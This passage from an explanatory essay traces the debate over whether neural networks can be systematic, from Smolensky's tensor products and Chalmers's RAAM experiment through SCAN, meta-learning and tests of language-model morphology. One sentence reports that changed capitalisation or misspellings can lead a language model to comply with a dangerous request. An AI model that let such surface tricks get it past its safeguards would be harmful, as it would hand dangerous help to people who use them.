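| Divide by 2 | (1, 0), which is cats | (0, 1), which is dogs |
| Multiply by the object vector | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Divide by 2 | (0, 1), which is dogs | (1, 0), which is cats |

The two sentences now have different codes, and a simple procedure that Smolensky calls unbinding recovers each word from its role. For each row of the grid, you multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in the role vector and add the results. For "cats chase dogs" and the subject role, the first row gives 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 and the second gives 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0.

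Unbinding works because of how the role vectors multiply with each other. The subject vector times itself is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, while the subject vector times the object vector is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Multiplying the sentence by the subject vector therefore doubles whatever fills the subject role and cancels whatever fills the object role. In symbols, if the sentence is S = f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂, where f stands for a filler, r for a role and ⊗ for the grid of products, then

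S·r₁ = f₁(r₁·r₁) + f₂(r₂·r₁).

The second term vanishes when r₂·r₁ is zero, and dividing by r₁·r₁ leaves the filler f₁.

The words can be patterns too. With the earlier codes, (1, 2) for cats and (2, 4) for dogs, and the same two roles, "cats chase dogs" becomes (3, −1, 6, −2) when we read the grid row by row, and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1, 6, 2). No number in either list represents only the cats or only the subject, but the same multiplication still recovers both words. If we choose (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, each role has its own column of the grid, and we are back to separate groups of units. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier connectionist schemes for structured data are likewise special cases of his own.

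A network can also work on the whole sentence at once, without extracting any words. In the example, reversing the sign of the second column turns the code for "cats chase dogs" into the code for "dogs chase cats". Because this reversal changes only the roles, it swaps the subject and object of any sentence in this code, including one about animals that the designer never considered. Smolensky proves similar results for standard operations on lists and trees. Removing the first item from a list, or taking the left branch of a tree, is a single linear transformation of the vector, which one layer of connections can carry out.

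This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for when they contrasted their tape machine with a network of labelled nodes. The operation depends on how the parts are arranged, and it works on every structure of the same form without a new connection for each.

### When recovery is exact and what it costs

The role vectors in the example are orthogonal, meaning that their product is zero, but exact recovery requires only that they be linearly independent, so that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we keep (1, 1) for the subject but change the object to (1, 0). "Cats chase dogs" then has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying by the subject vector gives (2, 1), which is mostly cats with some dogs mixed in. Multiplying by (0, 1) instead gives exactly (1, 0), the vector for cats. Smolensky proves that such an unbinding vector exists for every role if the roles are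 independent and each has only one filler. However, some later part of the network has to use the right unbinding vectors, which may differ from the role vectors.

With only two numbers in each role vector, there can be at most two independent roles, so the example has no independent role left for the verb. In general, *n* independent roles need at least *n* role units. With more roles than that, fillers leak into one another's positions, but the code degrades gradually, whereas a scheme that gave each role its own group of units would run out of groups. Smolensky estimated the leakage for role vectors that point in random directions. By his formula, with 1,000 role units, the expected errors add up to the size of the correct signal once there are about 40 bindings. He considered this estimate conservative because it counts every error at full size, when in practice many of them would cancel.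 McCoy and colleagues report that unbinding can still be very accurate when the roles are not independent.

Storing two sentences together brings the binding problem back. If we add the grids for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", we get the rows (2, 0) and (2, 0), the same rows we get by adding the grids for "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised this difficulty about units such as "John as subject", and multiplication alone doesn't remove it. Smolensky discusses a similar case with pairs of letters, and his remedy is to choose roles that mention the context. For example, we could bind "cats" to "subject of a sentence whose object is dogs" instead of just "subject".

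A role like that has parts of its own, so its vector is a product of vectors, and the code gets larger. The code also grows when one sentence sits inside another. If each word vector has 1,000 numbers and each role vector has 10, a simple sentence takes 10,000 numbers. Making it the object of "thinks" in "Mary thinks that cats chase dogs" means binding the whole grid to another role, which takes 100,000. "John says that Mary thinks that cats chase dogs" takes a million. In his conclusion, Smolensky warns of "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units and calls for ways to control it.

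Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations compress the tensor product to keep the vector size fixed. The method adds up the numbers in the grid along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges, so binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers produces another vector of 1,000. Because this loses information, unbinding gives only a noisy version of the filler, which the system has to compare with a stored list of known items to find the closest match. So a network can't have both exact recovery and a fixed vector size for structures of unlimited depth.

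### Containing parts and yielding them

The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew a distinction in 1990 that helps explain how "cats" can be part of (3, −1, 6, −2). A written sentence is concatenative, meaning that it literally contains its parts, so you can't write "cats chase dogs" without writing "cats". Other codes are only functionally compositional. One reliable, general process builds the whole from its parts and another recovers the parts, but the parts need not appear in the whole.

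In a simple arithmetic example, cats are assigned the number 1 and dogs the number 2, and a sentence is encoded as 2 raised to the subject's number times 3 raised to the object's number. "Cats chase dogs" is then 2 × 9 = 18, and "dogs chase cats" is 4 × 3 = 12. No part of either numeral stands for cats, but a reader can factorise the number to work out who is chasing whom.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's Classical theory requires concatenation because it holds that the parts of a mental sentence are physically present in it. The parts of a tensor product representation can be recovered from it, but they are not present in this sense. If recoverable parts are enough to explain systematic thought, connectionists can escape the dilemma of either leaving systematicity unexplained or building a symbol system. Whether they are enough depends partly on what a network can do with the representation without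 first extracting its parts.

### From active to passive in one step

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) concedes that a network would essentially be implementing a Classical system if it always had to unpack a code into words before using it. He designed an experiment, first reported in 1990, to show that unpacking isn't always necessary.

Chalmers used sentences of the form "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". With five names or verbs available for each position, there were 125 active sentences and 125 matching passive ones. He encoded them with Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Chalmers's network took in three items of 13 numbers each, compressed them into the activity of 13 middle units, and reconstructed all three from that activity.

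The RAAM compressed an active sentence in one round. For a passive sentence, it compressed "is loved" and "by John" separately and then combined the two results with "Michael". Every sentence became 13 numbers, however deep its tree. After training on all 250 sentences, the RAAM could decode each of them correctly.

Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 input units, 13 middle units and 13 output units, to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the 50 remaining active sentences. The RAAM decoded all 50 outputs into the correct passive sentences. Training from passive to active also gave 100% accuracy on new sentences.

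A network that had only memorised 75 unrelated pairs would have done no better than chance on the other 50, so the second network must have been responding to something the codes had in common. Chalmers concludes that it was sensitive to the sentences' structure without extracting their parts, and that it was in no sense implementing a Classical algorithm.

The result is real but narrow, because the RAAM had already trained on every test sentence. The sentences were new to the second network, but their codes had been made to fit the same scheme in advance. When Chalmers trained the RAAM on only a random sample, it generalised to other sentences to a limited extent. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to how he had coded the individual words, and reports 100% generalisation on Chalmers's original sentences with a different choice of codes. This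 supports the architecture, but it also means that success depended on the designer's choice of codes.

Chalmers himself says the training was unrealistic, because people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. With 75 of the 125 sentences in the training set, every name almost certainly appeared in both positions, so success on the rest shows only what Robert Hadley calls weak systematicity. Hadley examined six connectionist models of the period, including those of Chalmers and Smolensky, and found that none clearly demonstrated strong systematicity.

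The phrase "in no sense" is also too strong. Reversing a sign in the tensor product example gives exactly the same result as a rule for swapping subject and object, without extracting anything. A network with no extraction step doesn't go through the same stages as the usual symbolic program, but a symbolic rule could still describe what it does.

### Whether an absent part can cause anything

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin 1991, first published in 1990) argues that Smolensky's constituents can't explain why mental processes respond to structure, even if they can be recovered from the whole. In a Classical representation, the part is present whenever the whole is. If a mind has the mental sentence "John loves Mary", it has the symbol for John, and that symbol can affect what happens next. In a tensor product, only the units that hold the products are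 active. The vectors for the word and the role need not be active anywhere, and when they aren't, they can't cause anything.

The objection has some force, because a list of numbers doesn't determine its own parts. The code (1, 1, 1, −1) is the sum of cats-as-subject, (1, 1, 0, 0), and dogs-as-object, (0, 0, 1, −1). It is also the sum of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), and of infinitely many other pairs. Nothing in the list makes one of these divisions the real one. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues raise a similar issue when they complain that tensor products sacrifice role-filler independence. The vector for "cats" is the same in every role, but the pattern that the network holds changes with the role.

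Smolensky replied by separating what causes a network's behaviour from what explains it. He accepted that the activities and weights of the units cause the behaviour, and that the network runs no algorithm that manipulates the constituents. But he argued that the constituents explain which function the network computes and why it treats sentences with the same form alike. This fits his 1990 paper, which treats operations on lists and trees as mathematical relations between patterns, not necessarily as steps a network goes through. Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) describes a later version of the reply, in which mental representations are vectors that encode Classical trees, and argues that it still doesn't work.

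Smolensky is more convincing on this point, though his reply concedes more than it needs to. When a violin and a flute play together, the air at any point has only one pressure. A tuning fork at the violin's pitch will still respond to the violin, and will stop if the violinist stops. The violin's contribution has an effect even though it isn't present by itself anywhere. Similarly, if a later layer of a network multiplies its input by the subject vector, then replacing "cats" with "gorillas" in the subject role changes that layer's output, and replacing the object doesn't. We also have a reason to prefer one division of the list over the others, because the rest of the network uses that one. To determine whether a constituent is real, we therefore have to examine the processes that read the vector as well as the vector itself.

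Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that building a working model shows only that a network can be systematic. They held that it is a law that minds are systematic, so a theory has to explain why they must be. They agreed that Smolensky could wire a network to represent *aRb* if and only if it represents *bRa*, but he could equally well wire one to represent *aRb* if and only if it represents something unrelated, such as *zSq*.

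Chalmers replies that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks this counts against human systematicity. The test is whether brains that develop under normal conditions end up with the right wiring. A complete connectionist theory would therefore need to identify a property that makes a network systematic and explain why development reliably produces it. He says connectionists had identified such a property but had not explained why it reliably develops. Classical theorists face the same problem, as Aizawa's machine with the ranked names shows.

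These exchanges changed few minds. Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major defender of the Classical view who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity non-classically. Eric Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, agrees with the critics that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but maintains that the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers do not refute its conclusion.

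### What a construction leaves to learning

Smolensky's theorems show that vectors can hold structured sentences, that a network can recover the parts exactly under stated conditions, and that it can transform whole structures in one step. The claim that distributed patterns cannot do this is therefore false. The theorems don't show that any brain or trained network uses such a code. In Smolensky's construction, the designer chooses the roles, gives them independent vectors and supplies the matching unbinding vectors. A network that learns from examples would have to develop all of these together, although training rewards it only for the right output.

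Chalmers's networks learned their own codes for whole sentences, but he chose the pattern for each word. He also supplied the trees by deciding which three items the RAAM would compress at each step, and this solved much of the problem for the networks.

In 1990 Smolensky wrote that the learning rules and simulators of the time did not seem powerful enough for networks to learn their own representations of linguistic structure. He argued that his analysis would be needed even if networks could one day do this, because someone would have to explain how they represented sentences, and observation alone had not explained even much simpler networks. He, McCoy and their colleagues now use tensor products to look for such explanations, as a hypothesis to test on networks that nobody designed to contain them.

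## Small networks trained from scratch: what they learned and where they failed

Smolensky doubted in 1990 that the learning rules of the time could lead a network to develop structured representations by itself. We can test this directly by training a small network from random weights and seeing what it can do. Such a network is a poor model of a whole mind, but it makes a good experiment because the experimenter chooses every training example. If a network trained on 100 facts gets a 101st right, it can't have memorised the answer, and we can look for what it used instead.

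### Hinton's family trees

In early demonstrations of automatic generalisation, the experimenter had to give similar patterns to similar concepts. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, wanted a network to learn the patterns itself. He drew two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape, so that every English person had an Italian counterpart. The two trees contain 104 facts of the form "person, relationship, person", using 12 relationships such as father, aunt and nephew.

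The network received a person and a relationship and had to output the matching relatives. The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships, so nothing in it indicated that any two people were alike. The person units fed a group of six units and the relationship units fed another six, so each group had to encode its inputs as patterns. Two more layers led to 24 output units, one per person. Given Colin and "aunt", the network should switch on the units for both of Colin's aunts.

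Hinton trained it by back-propagation, still the basic method for training neural networks. After each example, the procedure measures the error at the output units and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts the weights to reduce it. For the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, the basic change is

Δw = −ε · δⱼ · yᵢ,

where ε is a small constant, δⱼ is the error signal that reaches the receiving unit and yᵢ is the activity of the sending unit. If the sending unit is off, the weight doesn't change.

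The network learned 100 of the facts after 1,500 passes through them. Hinton trained it twice, starting from different random weights, and tested it each time on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Simple association between people can't explain this, because the person in each test question had never appeared in training with the correct answer and had appeared with other answers.

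The six units that encoded people help explain this. One mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian counterpart, and learning facts about one family helped the network with the other. Another unit encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family, although the input specified neither. None of the six encoded a person's sex, probably because the relationship, such as "aunt", already determines the sex of the answer.

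Hinton tested the network on only four facts, and it generalised poorly when many facts were missing from its training. It learned which properties of people matter, but it didn't have to learn who was playing which part, because Hinton had given the first person, the relationship and the second person their own groups of units. Colin therefore had one code as the subject of a question and another as an answer, and nothing in the network marked them as the same person. Hinton recognised this problem but left it aside.

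Hinton now calls this system a "little language model". According to the trade publication *R&D World*, he says he meant it as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and that large language models are now the best model of how people understand language. His reason is that large models also turn words into features and use the features of the context words to predict the next word. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview on the Nobel Prize website, he hopes his prize will make him more credible when he says that these models "really do understand what they're saying". He was more cautious in 1986, when he suggested describing a unit by listing the people who activate it, to avoid awkward questions about whether the network understood what "old" means.

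The family-tree network and language models share a learning principle, but a language model has to work out from the words who did what to whom, which the family-tree network never had to do. Any evidence that language models understand language therefore has to come from studying language models.

### The past tense

English verbs are a harder case because they mix a regular pattern with exceptions. Children often say "went" at first, later say "goed", and eventually return to "went". The traditional explanation is that they first memorise words, then discover the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely, and finally learn which verbs are exceptions.

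Rumelhart and McClelland published a network in 1986 that went through similar stages with no stored rule and no list of exceptions. It had 460 units for the sound of the verb's stem, 460 for the sound of its past tense, and a single layer of adjustable connections between them. Each unit responded to features of runs of three sounds. They first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. The network began to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, but it recovered with more training.

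Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. They attributed the network's "goed" stage to its training schedule, which introduced many regular verbs at once, and argued that children's vocabularies do not change like that when the errors begin. They also noted that the network got about a third of new regular verbs wrong, and gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". A speaker who knows the rule will say "mailed" even without having heard it before. And because the network's input was only sound, it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense.

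These objections differ in how much they show about networks in general. "Ring" and "wring" are a problem for one input code, and adding units for meaning would separate them. "Membled" is more serious, because the network had no way to keep a new stem intact while adding an ending to it. The objection about the schedule has held up best. A learning curve can come from the order of the examples as much as from the learner, so a resemblance to children means little unless the examples resemble theirs. Pinker and Prince still thought association suited irregular verbs, which come in families such as "sing, sang" and "ring, rang", and they kept the rule for the rest.

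### Copying outside the training range

Keeping a stem intact is a kind of copying, and Marcus (2001) tested copying on its own in *The Algebraic Mind*. His network had to reproduce a binary number, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. It was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, such as 0010 and 1100. People who see a few such examples and are then given 1111 answer 1111, but the network answered 1110.

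The weight-change formula explains why. The correct value for the last output unit was 0 in every example, so training taught that unit to stay off. The last input unit was also always off, so yᵢ was zero and the connections leaving it kept their random starting values. The network learned to copy the other digits using other weights, and that learning did not carry over to the last digit. More training on even numbers only pushes the last output unit closer to 0.

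Marcus attributed the failure to the network's lack of a variable. A program can apply "for any *x*, output *x*" to a new item, whereas this network learned a separate association for each digit. Marcus has since argued for hybrid systems that combine networks with symbolic machinery.

Logic alone does not make 1110 a mistake, because "copy the first three digits and end in 0" fits all the training examples just as well as "copy the number". But people prefer "copy the number", and a model of people should prefer it too. The result also depends on how the numbers are encoded. If a single unit represented the whole number by its level of activity, a connection with a weight of 1 would copy odd and even numbers alike. Marcus accepted such cases, but he regarded a network of that kind as carrying out an operation over a variable, which he had said was needed.

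A transformer avoids the fault in Marcus's network because it applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, so what it learns about copying the first item can help it copy the fourth. It still has a similar difficulty with new items, because a token that never appeared in training has no trained vector.

### SCAN

Marcus's example was tiny, and by the 2010s much larger networks were translating between languages. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) therefore introduced SCAN, a bigger test for the leading translation networks of the time. Its 13 words combine into 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. One recurrent network read the command word by word and produced a vector, which a second recurrent network turned into actions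 one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of this design, with up to five training runs of each in every experiment.

| What the network trained on | What it then had to do | Accuracy of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" by itself, and the other verbs in all combinations | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
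| "Jump" by itself, and the other verbs in all combinations | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random test, a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But random selection makes the test commands similar to the training commands. Even when training covered only 2% of the commands, every test command without "and" or "after" had also appeared in training inside longer commands, eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this test requires only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale. They think the "jump" test is meant to test strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses.

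The networks did poorly on long sequences partly because they stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Its accuracy still fell with length, from about 96% on commands that need 24 actions to 23% on those that need 48.

A network that has seen "turn left" only by itself has still produced the action LTURN many times, because "walk left" also requires it, but it has produced JUMP only in response to "jump" alone. Lake and Baroni compared the network's vectors for different commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" at 0.73 and "walk" at 0.65. The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network's states did not group "jump" with the other verbs, so what it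 had learned about "run twice" did not help it with "jump twice".

The test was arguably unfair, since training on "jump" only by itself gives weak evidence that it combines with other words the way "walk" does. Lake and Baroni checked this by adding some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. So the network could learn how to combine "jump" with other words, but only gradually, whereas someone who grasps the rule can apply it to every combination at once.

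In a typical run, even the network that had nearly mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left". In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) tested new combinations of words that the network already knew well, such as "jump around right", and again found no systematic composition. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better. But in *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) report that their errors were also unsystematic, which suggests that these networks hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

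Lake and Baroni anticipated the reply that statistical learning always assumes test data from the same source as the training data. They answered that people don't need the sources to match when they already know the governing rules. That was a reasonable guess in 2017, but their paper included no human participants.

### Learning from many small languages

Lake and Baroni had also suggested a remedy, which was to train a network in many environments with similar rules so that it learns how to learn such rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), and this time they tested people too. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

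Each training episode is a short lesson in an invented language. A program makes up a random grammar with four words for coloured circles and three words that rearrange or repeat circles. The network receives a single input containing study examples with their answers and a new instruction to carry out.

In the language of Lake and Baroni's main test, "dax" could mean a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" means that the circle before it appears three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" puts the circle before it on both sides of the circle after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

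In the next episode, "dax" may mean blue or "repeat twice", so memorised meanings are useless. A method for working out meanings from the examples and combining them remains useful across episodes. Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 episodes, then froze the weights and gave it new languages.

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and answered 10 new instructions. Their answers matched the grammar exactly 80.7% of the time, and the network's did 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers according to the probabilities it gave them. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

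People and the network also made some of the same mistakes. Both sometimes translated each word into a single circle, as if "fep" were just another colour. This accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. Both also sometimes kept the circles in the order of the words when "kiki" required a swap. This mistake made up 23.3% of people's errors on instructions with "kiki" and 13.8% of the network's.

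The resemblance is less impressive because the network was trained to make human-like mistakes. The researchers deliberately put such errors in its training answers at roughly the human rate. When they took the network's most probable answer instead of sampling, the best of ten training runs got every instruction in the human test right. They also wrote a symbolic model that applies the grammar but occasionally makes the same errors, and it predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

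In a second experiment, 29 other people guessed the meanings of unfamiliar instructions without any examples, and the network predicted their guesses better than the symbolic model did. But the network had trained on some participants' guesses before predicting those of others, while the symbolic model had only three fixed biases. The network's greater flexibility counts in its favour as a model of behaviour, but it isn't evidence about whether people use symbols.

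On SCAN, an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" combinations wrong, while one trained with MLC got 0.22% wrong. In each training episode, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words of the same type, so that "jump" might temporarily mean what "walk" usually means. This taught the network that the verbs are interchangeable, which the 2017 networks had not learned. But they also supplied the word classes, if only by choosing which words to shuffle. MLC did not help with long sequences, where the network still failed on every command.

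### What the critics found

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Two groups re-examined their trained networks and disagreed.

Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 validation episodes whose grammars did not appear in training, but a grammar can count as new just because its words have different meanings. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the grammars' operations while ignoring which word named which. In 179 of the 200 episodes, the same combination of three operations had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have memorised sets of operations and used the study examples only to match words to operations.

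This weakens the evidence from the validation episodes but not the comparison with people. Lake and Baroni had excluded the grammar of the human test from training, along with any version of it that differed only in its labels.

Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on every instruction in the 200 episodes. On the three worst episodes, it succeeded in only 41%, 52% and 54% of attempts. In the worst, it kept confusing a word that meant "twice" with one that meant "thrice". The only study example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", but several other examples made it clear what the word for "thrice" meant, so a careful reader could have told the two words apart.

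The network they tested appears to be the one that had learned to make human-like errors, so even if it had learned its training perfectly, it would miss about one answer in five, which can't account for 41%. On the other hand, these are the three lowest scores out of 200, so they show that the network can fail badly but not how often it does.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) avoided the problem of learned errors by testing the version of the network trained only on grammatical answers. They kept the language of the human test, generated 100 new instructions, and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 instructions, always wrong on 25, and right under only some assignments on the other 24.

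In one of the mixed cases, the study examples for each version of the language show one colour word only by itself, and the network has to use it in a combination. The network succeeded 62% of the time when the held-out colour was green and 16% of the time when it was yellow. A rule about repeating or swapping circles would work as well for yellow as for green.

Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Lake responded by suggesting shuffling the study examples, in case the network had trouble with one particular order. Shuffling raised correct answers to the instruction from 46% to 64%, and the score for yellow rose to 41%, still the lowest of the six colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas see the effect of the order as a further sign of fragility, since the order carries no information about the language.

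Their other main test resembles Marcus's even-number example. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word meaning "repeat this *n* times" when *n* was in that range, though it did less well with the larger values. It couldn't learn "repeat once" or "repeat nine times", even when the answer was among the study examples and it only had to copy it. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably handle four either, though it had practised with three and five.

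Nobody has given these new tests to people, who made many mistakes on the original ones. Still, it is hard to believe that someone who can repeat a circle two, three and five times could not repeat it four times. The tests are good evidence that the network learned a family of rules from its training rather than the general notion of repeating something *n* times.

Lake and Baroni had already conceded much of this in their 2023 paper, where they wrote that meta-learning alone won't let a standard network handle episodes that differ in kind from those in its training. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, have since argued that people also depart from strict rules, so researchers should hold networks to the standard that people meet. They accept that a gap remains but think it is smaller than ever. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it is a weaker defense of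 the trouble with yellow circles unless people have the same trouble.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that even perfect scores would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic. This objection is a little too strict, because a training regime that dependably produced systematic networks would supply part of the developmental explanation that Chalmers said was missing. Woydt and colleagues agree that such a regime would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. The failures matter because they show that MLC does not yet produce systematic networks dependably.

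### From small networks to larger ones

Results on SCAN's "jump" test count against Eponon and colleagues, who cite SCAN in their case against current architectures. A transformer with ordinary training failed the test almost completely, but one built from the same standard components passed after different training, so the failure depended on the training as well as the network. The length test is more compatible with their view because both kinds of training failed there, although two failures do not show that all training would fail.

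*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar effect of training in a different setting. A network that had first learned from a range of related tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples.

The failure of a small network places no firm limit on what a large one can do. The 2017 networks started each experiment untrained, and their training examples included "jump" in only one context. A language model has already been trained on an enormous number of other words in many contexts when it processes a new one. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this kind of pretraining can give a network quite different inductive biases, the assumptions that determine which generalisation it learns when the examples allow several. Broad training on text may unintentionally produce biases similar to those that Lake and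 Baroni's method deliberately gave a small network.

Broad training does not always succeed. GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, as Goodale and Mascarenhas note. A network's success after training on 100,000 invented grammars also doesn't explain how children learn to combine words, since no child is trained that way. Lake and Baroni acknowledge this, and claim only that practice and incentives can improve systematicity.

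Small networks remain useful because researchers can easily change one part of the training data, for example by removing every rule of length four from 100,000 generated episodes, and train the network again. It is close to impossible to remove every example of a pattern from the trillions of words of human text used to train a language model, so tests of language models have to rely on tasks that are unlikely to have appeared in that text.

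## How language models behave on tests of rule-following

Fodor and Pylyshyn took people's systematic behaviour as evidence that people think in symbols. Language models now handle many new combinations as a rule requires, which raises the question of whether the same inference applies to them.

Different processes can give the same answer. Suppose a model reads the invented verb "florp" and writes "she florped". It may have a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, or it may rely on the resemblance between "florp" and verbs like "burp" and "slurp", whose past tenses end in "-ed". To tell which process the model uses, researchers need cases where the two would give different answers.

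### Three standards once applied to people

Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now show three properties that cognitive scientists used to treat as evidence of symbols in the human mind, at least when we judge networks by the standards we apply to people.

The first is compositionality. Their best-measured example is Lake and Baroni's small network, which followed new instructions about as accurately as people did. Their evidence for large language models is more anecdotal. A model can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, though few such poems could have been in its training text. They also report that changing the capitalisation or misspelling a word can lead a model to comply with a dangerous request, behaviour they call "more piecemeal than systematic".

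On productivity, Griffiths and colleagues cite a result about GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About 67% of the sentences it generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training text shared. This refutes the idea that the model only copied sentences and changed a few words. The new sentences also mostly obeyed the rules of syntax, which matters because an ungrammatical string such as "the dog are barking" would probably count as new too. The 67% figure should also be compared with a human baseline, because a long sentence by a human writer may well have a unique structure. For short runs of words, GPT-2's rate of novelty was similar to that of human text.

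The third property is having the right inductive biases. If someone tells you that "1, 2 → 3" is valid and asks for another example, you might offer "3, 4 → 5" because you assume the string is about counting. Another learner might offer "3, 4 → 3", which shares more characters with the original. Language models do worst on this standard. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner needs between 10 million and 100 million words, while large models train on trillions. Models trained on human-sized amounts have much less impressive linguistic abilities. However, a network first trained on many small languages could learn a new formal language from a few examples, so the need for vast data may come from how a network starts out.

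Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these behaviours no longer support the view that people think in symbols. This follows only if the networks don't use symbols themselves. If they do, they are new cases of systematic behaviour accompanied by symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference looks stronger. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this by asking defenders of symbols for either a new kind of evidence or an account of how networks produce the behaviour by implementing symbols.

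### Choosing between -ity and -ness

English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity", as in "availability", and adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Among adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous", some take "-ity" and others take "-ness". In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) used this variation to test GPT-J, an older open model whose training text is public.

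They generated 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that none occurred in the training text. They then compared GPT-J's choices with those of two much simpler programs that had learned from the same text. One program extracts rules, such as "-ity after -tive", and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The other stores every known adjective with its noun and chooses the noun ending whose adjectives have the greatest total similarity to the new word.

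The two programs matched GPT-J equally often, in 89.3% of cases for "-able" and 99.7% for "-ish", so these regular cases could not show whether GPT-J used rules or similarity. The invented adjective "pepulative" is a more useful test. Among nouns formed from adjectives ending in "-lative", 88 end in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness", and the rule program chose "-ity". But a similar word, "manipulativeness", occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J chose "-ness", as did the similarity program when it counted every occurrence of each word.

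Across all the "-ous" words, the similarity program matched GPT-J's choices in 70.3% of cases and the better version of the rule program in 65.7%. For "-ive" words the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The results for invented words therefore favour similarity only slightly, and each program fails to predict about three choices in ten.

Hofmann and colleagues' second argument uses words that GPT-J had seen in training. If a rule produces "selfishness" afresh each time, it should not matter how often the word occurred in training. They compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. For every ending and every prompt they tried, GPT-J preferred the attested noun more strongly when it was frequent, and they conclude that it handles none of the endings by rule. That does not seem to follow, because a system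 could memorize common words and still apply a rule to new ones. Frequency would then affect its confidence about the words it had memorized. Better evidence against a strict rule is that, with one of the 12 prompts, GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", which a rule of adding "-ness" after "-ish" would not produce.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The similarity program again matched the majority best, at 76% for "-ive" and 64% for "-ous", but only in a version that counts each known word once, however common it is. GPT-J agreed with the majority on 63.2% and 50.3% of these words. GPT-4, the more advanced model, agreed on 44% and 40%, both below the 50% expected by chance. People too seem to generalise by resemblance when forming these nouns, but unlike people, the models give frequent words too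 much weight. The test doesn't cover syntax, where the case for rules is strongest.

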